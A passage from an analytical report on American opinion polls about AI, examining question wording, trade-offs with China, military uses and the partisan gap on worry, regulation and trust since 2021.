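| The Economist/YouGov, 9–11 May | "How do you feel about the pace at which AI is advancing?" | Too fast 71%, right pace 27%, too slowly 2% |
| The Economist/YouGov, 29 May–1 June | "Do you think AI is advancing too quickly or too slowly?" | Too fast 65%, right pace 22%, too slowly 1%, don't know 12% |
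| AP-NORC, September | Whether AI is developing too fast, too slow or about right | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September | Which of four courses US companies should take | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47%, other answers 23% |

The two Economist/YouGov polls come close to an experiment on the effect of offering a "don't know" option. They were three weeks apart and had similar sample sizes (1,549 and 1,604), but only the later one offered "don't know". The share saying "too fast" fell by six points, or a twelfth, and the share content with the pace fell by five points, or almost a fifth. The larger proportional drop among those content with the pace would make sense if people without a view tend to choose the middle answer when they have to pick one. The evidence is suggestive at best, because the wording also changed and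 each drop is only slightly larger than its margin of error.

Pew and AP-NORC published almost the same headline result, but their findings differ more when people who were unsure are left out. Among those who took a position, 75% told Pew that AI was advancing too quickly, and 74% said so in the later YouGov poll. AP-NORC's figure stays near 65%. AP-NORC also found far more people who thought AI was advancing too slowly, 8% compared with 1% or 2% in the other polls. It polled after the September calls for a slowdown, which might have been expected to raise worry, although Trump's opposition may have pushed some Republicans the other way.

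Quinnipiac's September question asked what should be done about AI development, and 47% chose slowing it while 30% chose stopping it. The combined 77% is well above the 64% who told AP-NORC that development was too fast. One reason may be that the option to stop gave a purpose, evaluating safety, and applied only to "powerful" systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reported that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

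Support for stopping AI development depends heavily on which alternatives a poll offers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause. In *Politico*'s poll, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to warrant a pause. When Quinnipiac also offered slowing down as an option, only 30% chose to stop.

These numbers are consistent if many people who would rather slow AI down also accept a pause when a pollster asks only about a pause. For Quinnipiac's 30% to rise to 65%, about three-quarters of those who preferred slowing would have to accept one. In the Future of Life Institute (2025) survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development, so more than a third of the sample must have supported both that and the pause. The 30% is therefore a fair estimate of how many people prefer stopping, and the two-thirds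 is closer to how many would tolerate it.

Some questions about pace measure surprise rather than approval. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected. Some of them may have been pleased, and some of the people who didn't give that answer may have expected rapid progress and dreaded it.

### Regulation in general and particular rules

In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 65% said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI, 8% said "too much" and 26% said "about the right amount". Quinnipiac's March poll offered only two answers, that the government was or was not doing enough, and 74% said it was not. The nine-point difference is too large to be sampling error alone. Some people who would choose "about the right amount" evidently say the government is not doing enough when there is no middle option.

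Specific rules get even more support. In July, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 adults, found that 89% favoured making companies disclose safety test results, 89% favoured independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment, and 80% favoured federal power to block a risky system. Support for a specific new rule can exceed the share who say the government has done too little, because a respondent can favour disclosure without having thought about what the government already does, and a rule described only by its benefits is easy to approve.

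Mentioning a drawback does not seem to change this much. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% backed independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". But that drawback falls on companies, and a majority of respondents already wanted development to slow. Pollsters would learn more by naming a drawback that would affect respondents themselves, such as higher prices or later access to a useful medical tool.

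Near-unanimous survey results usually mean that the question was too easy to agree with. Gallup found in 2025 that 97% of Americans agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. When it asked who should write them, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together and 16% chose each company writing its own. Respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. The 97% therefore includes many people who would be satisfied with an industry code, and a member of Congress could cite the figure while voting against any law. Respondents had a clearer preference on testing, which 72% wanted independent experts to do.

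Asking people to choose between policies makes it harder for them to give a vague yes. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) describes the institute's June poll, which asked likely voters to make such choices. Respondents chose mandatory safety and security standards whenever these were an option, and the option of no regulation always lost. The institute wrote the alternatives, but the result is consistent with independent polls.

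The least popular proposal in that poll was pre-emption, under which federal law would override the states' AI laws. Yet in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead on regulation, while only 15% wanted the states to. TechNet's poll also found a large majority for a single national standard. Respondents may want the federal government to lead without wanting it to cancel state laws in the meantime. They may also be reacting to the wording, since the same bill can sound like a gain when described as setting a "single national standard" and a loss when described as "pre-empting state laws".

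### Trust in whoever would enforce the rules

People can want AI regulated without trusting the government to do it. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), the questionnaire for its February survey, has separate questions about confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively and confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. Yam told 80,000 Hours that earlier Pew surveys had found little confidence in either, among experts as well as the public. In AP-NORC's September poll, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, although many of them would disapprove of almost anything he did.

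Public trust in companies is also low. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Quinnipiac found in September that 24% had at least some trust in the leaders of AI companies and 45% had none at all. When Verasight asked about regulations that the industry had drafted, 43% said they were designed mainly to benefit the companies and 9% mainly to protect the public.

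This distrust could matter once Congress considers an actual bill. Opponents could argue that the new agency would be incompetent, or that the companies had written the rules, without arguing against safety. Many people who tell pollsters they want regulation already believe one or the other. Support for regulation in principle is best read as an upper limit on support for any particular law.

### Leading questions, agreement and question order

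A leading question gives respondents a reason for one answer before they choose. In September 2025, Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" to develop biological or nuclear weapons or to blackmail users. Of 2,000 adults, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The examples make "no" sound reckless, and they combine two very different harms. Since the question asked only whether such uses were possible, 63% is surprisingly low.

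Pollsters can also include a reason in the answer option. A memo by Public Citizen (2026) cites a poll in which 76% of voters preferred a candidate who supports regulating AI "because the risks it poses are so large". Voters who want regulation only to protect artists' copyright, for example, have no accurate answer to choose, and a campaign that quoted the result would be claiming that they support an argument about risk.

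Agree-disagree questions can inflate agreement because some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, out of politeness or to save effort. Survey researchers call this acquiescence. In the late-May Economist/YouGov poll, respondents saw five unattributed statements adapted from remarks by Pope Leo XIV, AI executives and a critic of AI. Majorities agreed with four, including 54% who agreed with a claim by OpenAI's Sam Altman that AI will change jobs much as earlier tools did, allowing people to do more. Yet in the same poll only 17% expected AI's effects on the economy to be mostly or entirely positive, and 41% expected them to be mostly or entirely negative. The two views don't strictly contradict each other, but the 54% is not reliable evidence of optimism about work.

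Researchers can measure acquiescence by giving half the sample a statement and the other half its opposite. Suppose 66% of one half agreed that AI development should slow down and 46% of the other half agreed that it should not. Those figures add up to 112%, so at least 12 points would be agreement for its own sake. None of the AI polls described here used this method. However, the Ipsos poll in Public Citizen's memo, in which 66% agreed that AI development needed to slow, got nearly the same result as questions that offered "too fast" and "too slow" side by side. Acquiescence therefore probably didn't create the majority for slowing down. People also don't agree with every statement, since only 22% agreed with the one about extinction.

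Earlier questions can influence later ones by bringing something to mind or by making respondents want to appear consistent. In its February questionnaire, Pew asked about the pace of AI before asking whether people owned thermostats, doorbells or vacuum cleaners that use AI. In the reverse order, some respondents might have judged the pace with a harmless device such as a vacuum cleaner in mind. Pew randomised the order of its questions on confidence in the government and in companies, since respondents might view either more favourably straight after considering the other. Randomising keeps this influence from favouring one side in the overall results, though it can still affect individual interviews.

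### Answers from people without an opinion

A non-attitude is an answer that someone gives on the spot without having held an opinion before. Survey questions about AI tend to produce them because nearly everyone has heard of AI but few people follow it closely. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) surveyed 5,154 adults in July 2026 and found that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works. When asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, respondents got 48% right on average. Among daily AI users, 82% said they understood the basics, but their average score was 49%.

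Yam said Pew writes questions for people like a retired aunt who has not used a computer at work for at least a decade. Pew asks about broad attitudes and avoids terms like "algorithmic bias". Even "AI recognises patterns in data" would be too technical, because some respondents would wonder what counts as data. Pew also often offers a "not sure" option, which around a fifth of respondents choose on some questions. A third of respondents were not sure whether AI would benefit or harm them personally, and Yam compared them to undecided voters.

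In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey, only 1% gave no opinion on whether the government had done too little, but 33% were unsure whether the federal government or the states should lead. Part of the gap may come from how visibly the pollster offered "not sure" as an answer. A gap would also be expected if the public wants something done but has not thought about who should do it.

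Interviewing the same people twice is a more direct test of whether they hold fixed opinions. If some respondents do and the rest answer at random each time, the correlation between the two sets of answers will be about equal to the share with fixed opinions. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's two surveys, the correlation was 0.64 for AI's expected effect on the country and 0.55 for local data centres. On this simple model, over a third of the answers about AI's effect were guesses.

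That is almost certainly too pessimistic, because real changes of mind and small shifts along the scale also lower the correlation. Opposition to data centres grew by 12 points in those months, so many people did change their minds. Opinions about AI's effects were also nearly as stable as people's reports of how often they had used AI, a factual question for which the correlation was only 0.66.

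Random answers, like bogus ones, would do little to create a large majority. Even if a third of respondents had picked evenly among the three options on regulation, about 85% of the others would have had to choose "too little" to produce the summer's 68%. People without an opinion could inflate the majority more if they all lean towards the answer that sounds responsible. But ignorance does not seem to drive the strongest worry. In Quinnipiac's March results, 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 50% of those who said they knew a great deal.

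## Poll questions on AI, China and military use

Most poll questions about regulating AI leave out the White House's main argument against it, that slowing down would help China. To have respondents weigh a drawback like this, pollsters use trade-off questions, which make people choose between two goals, such as AI safety and staying ahead of a rival. In the main national polls of this kind since 2025, support for caution has ranged from 43% to 80%, and speed has not clearly won in any of them. Support for caution is lowest when a question presents Chinese success as a possible result of regulation. But the questions also differ in many other ways, so the polls alone can't show how much of the drop comes from mentioning China.

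### Trade-offs between caution and speed

The largest majorities for caution on AI come from questions that don't say it would weaken the United States against other countries. In 2025 Gallup surveyed adults for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit group concerned with American competitiveness in technology. Vigers and Lall reported in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80% wanted the government to keep safety and security rules even if AI developed more slowly. In a December poll by Fox News (2025), 80% of registered voters also chose caution, although one of the two answers mentioned China. In May, Fox News (2026) asked voters to choose between the public interest and innovation, without mentioning China, and 80% again chose the cautious answer.

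Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* found that a smaller majority, 62%, favored strict rules in March 2025. In a Napolitan News Service poll a year later, 43% of voters thought limited regulation was a bigger risk than strict regulation helping China. Politico's *Poll* (2026), published in May, reported an even split among Trump voters who identify with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement.

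| Poll | Cautious answer | Other answer | Cautious | Other | Unsure or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall, for Gallup, 2025 (adults) | Keep "rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means reducing the rules | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| Change Research, March 2025 (registered voters) | "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation" | Fewer rules, to promote innovation and competitiveness, even if AI becomes riskier | 62% | 20% | 18% |
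| Fox News, December 2025 (registered voters) | "Careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States" | "Rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 (registered voters) | The bigger risk is letting companies develop AI with limited regulation | The bigger risk is strict regulation that "might allow countries like China to become the world leader" | 43% | 33% | 23% |
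| Politico, May 2026 (MAGA Trump voters) | Make sure AI is safe and well regulated, even if China develops faster | Develop AI as quickly as possible to beat China, even with fewer safeguards | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| Fox News, May 2026 (registered voters) | Put the public interest first, "even if it slows innovation" | Put innovation first, even if the public faces more risk | 80% | 19% | Under 1% |

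*Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz) reports on a Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters in April 2026, in which a majority preferred stricter rules even if these might let China take the lead. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises Politico's September poll. Most respondents thought AI could destroy humanity, but the sample was split on whether it was acceptable to slow down, and perhaps fall behind, to reduce that risk.

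Caution did poorly in September, even though the danger in question was the end of humanity. A respondent could reasonably doubt that an American slowdown would remove the danger if other countries carried on, and so might reject a unilateral slowdown but still favour a joint one.

### Why the results differ

The two Fox News polls don't show whether mentioning China changes opinion, because their questions also differed in another way. Both polls used the same kind of sample and found voters favoring caution by 80% to 19%. The December question mentioned China but gave no downside to careful development, so voters could choose it and still expect to stay ahead. The May question left China out and presented slower innovation as a downside of caution. Mentioning China may have lowered support for caution in December while the lack of a stated downside raised it.

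The results by age support this reading. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that in December voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to choose careful development. By May the order had reversed. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 88% of the oldest voters put the public interest first, compared with 66% of the youngest. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 56% of adults 65 and over said American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. The prospect of a lead over China may therefore have drawn some older voters towards faster development in December, even though the overall result was the same.

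Besides mentioning China, Napolitan News Service's question differs from the others in two ways. First, Napolitan asked which of two risks was bigger, and a voter can think that losing to China would be worse but still want strict rules because they think the loss is unlikely. Second, the question contrasted "limited" with "strict" regulation, so people who wanted something in between had no obvious answer.

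Napolitan's poll also had many more undecided respondents. Its online respondents could select "not sure", and 23% did. Fox News apparently recorded "don't know" only when voters volunteered it, and almost none did. But this explains little of the difference in support. Among people who took a side, 90% chose caution in Gallup's survey and 57% in Napolitan's, a gap of 33 points compared with 37 when the undecided are included.

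The choice between adults and registered voters can't explain much either, because Fox News and Napolitan both polled registered voters and got very different results. But Fox News interviewed most of its voters by phone, while Napolitan polled online. Some people may find it easier to tell a live interviewer that they want "careful development" than that they would take more risks.

The questions also vary in how certain the downside is. In Napolitan's question, strict rules "might" help China, and in Change Research's, the United States would "potentially" lose its lead. Politico presented faster Chinese development as a consequence that respondents had to accept. But someone who believes the United States is far ahead could comfortably accept faster Chinese development without expecting China to overtake it.

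When Pew Research Center asked U.S. adults in June which country was more advanced in AI, 12% said the United States, 36% said China, 18% said they were about equal and 33% were not sure. A question about losing America's lead therefore rests on a premise that only about one in eight adults accepts. Those who think China is already ahead may decide that regulation would put less at risk, or that moving quickly is more urgent.

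The half-dozen polls differ in at least as many ways, so many explanations fit their results equally well. To isolate the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to split one sample at random and ask each half a version of the question that differed only in whether it mentioned China, as researchers do in randomised framing studies. With 2,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.7, the margin of error on the difference between the halves would be about 5.7 points, which is small enough to detect a ten-point effect but not a three-point one.

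A June result from the AI Policy Institute shows how much the alternative offered can affect support for a policy, even when the question doesn't mention China. Likely voters preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI-specific rules by 57% to 21%. When the alternative was data centres with guardrails, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%. That 19-point drop is about half the difference between the Gallup and Napolitan polls.

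Security can also be a reason for caution. In a 2024 poll reported by Time, the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between moving as fast as possible, to be the first country with extremely powerful AI, and a "careful controlled approach" that included keeping tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries. Among both Democrats and Republicans, 75% preferred the careful approach. Voters who wanted above all to protect the country had good reason to choose it, so the result is weak evidence of how voters would weigh safety against security.

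### How the parties differ

Politico's May poll found a larger division among Trump voters than most pollsters find between the parties on safety rules. MAGA voters split 42% to 42% on whether to put safe and well-regulated AI first even if China developed faster, while 54% of other Trump voters put it first.

Politico also reported that 55% of MAGA voters thought the administration had done enough to ensure that the United States leads in AI, compared with 43% of other Trump voters and 26% of Kamala Harris voters. MAGA voters may have taken their priorities from Trump, or they may have been drawn to him because they already cared more about competition with China. A single poll can't distinguish between these explanations.

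Voters can put speed first and still want rules. About three in four Trump voters wanted either strict regulation or broad principles for companies to work out, while only 13% said the federal government should stay out of AI and leave it to the market. Dean Ball, the lead author of the administration's AI Action Plan, told Politico that Republican voters mostly didn't accept that having no regulation was best.

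The table shows how Democrats and Republicans answered other questions about caution and about America's place in the world. Pollsters differ in how they classify independents who lean toward a party, so small differences between the partisan gaps mean little.

| Position | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the public interest before innovation (Balara, 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
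| See limited regulation as a bigger risk than strict rules that might help China (Napolitan News Service's *39% Say AI is Good for America* (2026)) | 42% | 48% | 6 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| Control exports of AI to adversaries (AI Policy Institute, 2026) | 61% | 72% | 11 |
| Say US leadership in AI is extremely or very important (Pew Research Center, 2026) | 34% | 54% | 20 |
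| Coordinate AI regulation with other countries (Balara, 2026) | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
| Develop AI with a broad group of allies (Vigers and Lall, 2025) | 58% | 30% | 28 |

The parties differ much less on whether to be careful than on how the United States should deal with other countries. Slightly more Republicans than Democrats gave the cautious answer in Napolitan's poll, but with about 400 voters from each party, a six-point gap would be within the margin of error. The 11-point gap on export controls is probably real but barely statistically significant. More Republicans than Democrats (65% to 56%) also favoured testing the most capable models for national security risks. A national security argument can therefore raise or lower Republican support for government control of AI.

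### American leadership in AI

Pew asked about leadership without including a trade-off. In June, 43% of adults said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI, 34% said it was somewhat important and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Answers differed widely by age and party, and men were more likely than women to say it was extremely or very important (50% compared with 36%).

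Headlines about this subject depend on which answers the pollster adds together. In 2025, Gallup found that 79% of respondents thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's figure was 43%, but it rises to 77% if "somewhat important" counts. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds*, from a research organisation that often works for the US government, drew a stronger conclusion than Pew's answers would support. RAND asked different questions at a different time, so both surveys may be accurate. RAND also noted that after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its chatbot in January 2025, Americans downloaded it more than any other app in Apple's and Google's stores. People may want the United States to lead in AI without feeling that they should avoid Chinese products.

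The people who want the United States to lead in AI are mostly the same people who want safety rules. In Gallup's survey, 79% wanted the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and 80% wanted to keep safety rules even if development slowed, so at least 59% must have held both views. Change Research found in March 2025 that 65% of voters thought it was worth trying to preserve the American lead over China. People who want both leadership and safety rules would presumably prefer policies that offered both, and a trade-off question measures which they would give up if they had to choose.

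### Working with other countries

Fox News asked in May whether the United States should "coordinate AI regulations with other countries" or act independently. Voters split 51% to 49%. Those who answered "both" had to pick one, so the results don't show how many wanted some of each. Independents split evenly, and the oldest voters favoured coordination slightly more than the youngest (54% compared with 49%).

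Gallup found much less division. Among all adults, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies and 14% on its own. Even among Republicans, only 19% wanted the country to develop AI alone, while six in ten told Fox News that it should regulate AI independently.

Republicans may be more willing to share technology than rules. How the questions describe the partners probably matters too, since "other countries" could include China, while Gallup specified allies and friends. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 55% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans supported coordinating standards with allies, a much smaller gap than Fox News found. A joint slowdown would need an agreement with China, which none of these questions mentioned, and support for working with allies is weak evidence that the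 public would back such an agreement.

### Military uses of AI

Gallup's questions about weapons give the clearest sign that a rival's behaviour changes people's answers. Vigers and Lall reported in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 39% of adults supported American development of autonomous weapons that use AI, while 48% opposed it. When Gallup asked about a situation in which other nations developed such weapons first, 53% supported American development and 32% opposed it.

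Both results came from one survey, so differences between pollsters can't explain the change. But if the same people answered both questions, some may have felt they were expected to reconsider when they reached the second. Most respondents would have found the situation plausible, because 87% thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years.

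Gallup asked Americans whether AI would improve or reduce the quality of five areas of military operations, and between 20% and 32% answered "don't know" on each. Among those who gave an opinion, more expected improvement than decline in detecting threats, analysing intelligence and using weapons safely.

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied military AI in more detail. For the study, the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people online in January 2026, 1,000 each in the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Taiwan and five EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain). Respondents rated six uses of military AI from 1 to 7 for how appropriate they were. In three, AI did not directly use lethal force. It found enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommended evacuation routes, or controlled drones that disrupted enemy communications.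 In the other three, it identified targets for future air strikes, suggested attack options during combat, or ran a defence system that destroyed enemy units without human intervention.

People in every country rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the fully autonomous defence system lowest of all. Still, the system's average rating fell below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. This result is more favourable than Gallup's for autonomous weapons in the United States. One likely reason is that the scenario described a defensive system, and Jungherr and colleagues expected moral objections to matter more for an offensive one.

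The researchers then estimated which attitudes went with overall support for the six uses. The strongest predictor was seeing AI as beneficial to society. Among people in the same country who were alike on the other measures, each extra point on the seven-point benefits scale went with 0.45 points more support, and each extra point of hawkishness, meaning willingness to use military force, went with 0.17 points more. Only about 5% of the variation in support was between countries, so views differed far more within each country than between the average American, German and Chinese respondents.

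The belief that machines should never make life-and-death decisions was almost unrelated to support for the six uses as a whole, but it predicted lower support for the autonomous defence system. The moral argument against "killer robots" seems to have a narrow effect on opinion, and someone can accept it while approving of AI that reads satellite images.

People who thought AI was riskier were slightly more supportive of military AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Each extra point on the risk scale went with 0.10 points more support, so someone three points higher on the scale would be only 0.3 points more supportive. The risks included job losses, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and threats to humanity's existence.

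Jungherr and colleagues suggest two explanations. The first is that people who fear AI because it is powerful may also think their own armed forces need it if other countries have it. Gallup's finding on autonomous weapons fits this explanation. The second is that a high risk score may partly reflect a belief that AI is important, and people who think a technology is important may see it as both useful and dangerous.

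A more mundane explanation is that some people choose high numbers on any scale. This could also explain why people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive of military AI, when the researchers had expected them to see less need for it. But the same habit should have produced a positive link between support for military AI and moral opposition to autonomous weapons, and there was none for the six uses combined. The habit is therefore unlikely to be the full explanation.

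Whichever explanation is right, general worry about AI doesn't reliably predict opinion on its military use. Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but many of them may oppose limits on how the armed forces use it, such as the limits at issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

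## How the gap between Republicans and Democrats on AI has changed since 2021

Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats in 2021, but by 2026 Democrats were more worried. Headlines often combine worry with support for regulation, trust in the federal government to regulate AI, and opinions of AI companies. The partisan gap in trust has reversed even more sharply than the gap in worry since Trump returned to office. The parties also now differ in their opinions of AI companies, after having almost no gap before. They still largely agree on specific safety rules.

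### Worry about AI

Pew Research Center has repeated its question about concern and excitement over AI every year since 2021. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) gives the party figures up to 2025. *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs* (Anderson and Bishop, September 2026) updates them, and Roser reported its main results. The table adds the figures for all adults from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*. Pew groups independents with the party they lean towards.

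| More concerned than excited | All adults | Democrats | Republicans | More concerned party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 31% | Mid-40s (estimate) | Republicans, by roughly 14 points |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% | 59% | Republicans, by 13 |
| 2025 | 50% | 51% | 50% | Level |
| 2026 | 52% | 56% | 49% | Democrats, by 7 |

The Republican figure for 2021 is an estimate based on the other two numbers in its row. Pew used slightly different wording that year, which probably affected both parties similarly.

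Between 2021 and 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release in late 2022, concern about AI rose by about 15 points in both parties, so the gap between them stayed the same. Between 2023 and 2026, concern fell by 10 points among Republicans and rose by 10 among Democrats. Concern among all adults was 52% in both 2023 and 2026.

Sampling error is unlikely to explain the Democratic lead in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) reported a margin of error of 1.8 points for its June survey. If each party's supporters made up a little under half the sample, the margin of error on the seven-point gap is about four points. The six-point change since 2025 is less certain, because its margin of error is about five points.

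Other pollsters also found worry growing on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that the share of liberals who were worried about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. In December 2025, Fox News found that the share of voters extremely or very worried about AI had risen by seven points in two years, and by 10 among Democrats. Neither pollster found the large fall that Pew found among Republicans, so the evidence is stronger for the rise among Democrats.

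The size of the current gap depends heavily on the question. In September 2026, YouGov found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered the risks of AI "very serious", a gap of 24 points. AP-NORC found a 22-point gap on whether AI was developing too fast. But an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey over the summer found a gap of only 5 points on AI's effect on the country, with 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans expecting it to be negative.

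In the Annenberg survey, 22% of Democrats and 19% of Republicans expected a "very negative" effect. The parties differed little in how strongly they worried, so intensity probably doesn't explain the wide gap on "very serious". The wording of the questions may matter more. The timing may too, because YouGov and AP-NORC polled after Trump had publicly rejected the calls for a slowdown.

The gap also varies by subject. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys found the widest gap on the environment, where 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to have a negative effect. On jobs, the figures were 66% and 50%. The gap was nine points on both privacy and children's safety online, and four on medical research. Voters seem to differ most about AI on subjects the parties already argued about.

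### Support for regulation

Majorities of both parties say the government has done too little to regulate AI, but the Democratic majority is much larger. Between the spring and summer surveys, the share rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, though neither increase is statistically significant. The gap was 24 points in spring and 22 in summer, so there is no sign that it was growing.

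The parties are much closer on specific rules. Tech.co's *Americans Want AI Regulation, Regardless of Political Party* described a poll of 1,007 likely voters in which 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans wanted a guaranteed off switch. In each party, 72% supported mandatory safety tests before release.

These results are compatible, because someone who says the government has done "too little" is also judging the people in charge of it. Republicans who want mandatory testing may be more reluctant than Democrats to criticise a Republican administration. If this reluctance explains much of the 22-point gap, the gap should shrink under a Democratic president.

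### Trust in the government and in AI companies

Republicans now trust the government to regulate AI more than Democrats do, a reversal from when Joe Biden was president. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* compared answers from 2024, under Biden, with those from February 2026, a year into Donald Trump's second term.

| Not too much or no confidence in... | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
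|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

In 2024, Republicans were 16 points more sceptical of the government than Democrats were. By 2026 the gap had reversed, with Democrats 13 points more sceptical. Democrats' views changed about twice as much as Republicans' did. Most Republicans lacked confidence in the government under both presidents, so having their own party in power reassured only some of them.

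A different Pew question suggests that the reversal came quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump's inauguration, Anderson and Bishop found that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. Few people could have judged the results of the new government's AI policy by then, so many were probably judging its leaders. The percentages aren't comparable with those in the table, because this question asked about "the U.S." alongside the European Union and China. Democrats trusted the European Union (54%) more than the United States, while only a third of Republicans trusted the European Union. Most people in both parties distrusted China.

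People's answers may reflect their views on policy as well as party loyalty. Trump reversed some of Biden's oversight of AI, which gave Democrats who wanted strict rules good reason to lose confidence and Republicans who feared heavy regulation equally good reason to gain it. These voters would give the same answers as people who answered out of party loyalty alone.

The partisan gap has also widened in the reputations of several technology companies. Axios (2026) reported that OpenAI's reputation score in the annual Axios Harris Poll 100 was one point higher among Republicans than Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also grew for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok. Anthropic was an exception, with a gap of one point. It had clashed with the administration after refusing to lift safeguards against using its models for mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and this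 may have kept its reputation from splitting by party as its rivals' did.

These scores are less precise than the poll's size suggests. Axios (2026) explained that 18,523 people took the ratings survey, but each rated only three companies they knew, leaving about 325 ratings per company. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the margin of error on a gap between the parties would be about five points. OpenAI's 12-point gap would then exceed that margin, but Anthropic's true gap could be several points in either direction. Harris also changed its scoring in 2026, removing attributes such as "Values" and "Good Causes". Company scores under the old and new methods differed by only 0.1 points on average, but scores for one company or one party could have changed more.

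In the same poll, 44% of Republicans and 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive in the past year. The Washington Times (2026) cited these figures in an article claiming that Democrats "have almost no favorable view" of AI companies, but none of the results support that claim.

### A misreading of the Annenberg survey

A more consequential error involves two figures of 65 from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's spring survey. In that survey, 65% of all respondents said the government had done "too little" to regulate AI. On a separate question, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, a gap of 65 points.

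ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* conflated the two figures. It said that Democrats, independents and Republicans wanted more regulation "in roughly equal measure", and that the partisan gap was between 65 and 76 points on almost every other issue but "shrinks to almost nothing" on AI. Later in the article, it correctly gave the gap on AI as 65 points.

Both parts of the claim are wrong. Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say "too little", so the two parties did not agree equally. The gaps of up to 76 points came from the question about Harris and Trump, which also showed a very large gap on AI. A proper comparison of AI with immigration would use the same question for both issues, either the one about Harris and Trump or one about regulation.

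The Annenberg Public Policy Center made the mistake easier to make by putting the Harris results under the heading "AI regulation preferences less polarized", although the results measured opinions of the candidates. It was right that those opinions were less polarized on AI than on other issues. The 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 or 76 on immigration, inflation and the economy, and 22% of people in each party thought Harris would have done about the same on AI. Most voters preferred either Trump or Harris, and somewhat fewer applied that preference to AI.

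### Local and state officials

Early surveys of officials found more agreement between the parties than there is now. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers from 2022 and from 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently in both years, but Republicans moved towards majority support between the two surveys. Members of the public in both parties were also growing more worried about AI during this period.

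Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, emailed a similar survey to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices in 44 states. They also did case studies of AI laws that Idaho, Colorado and Illinois had passed between 2019 and 2022. Both the survey and the case studies showed broad support across the parties, including for rules that might have been controversial.

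The researchers identified four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party dispute:

- **Problem definition.** Legislators may treat AI as a new technical problem, or as part of an older dispute such as racial bias in policing.
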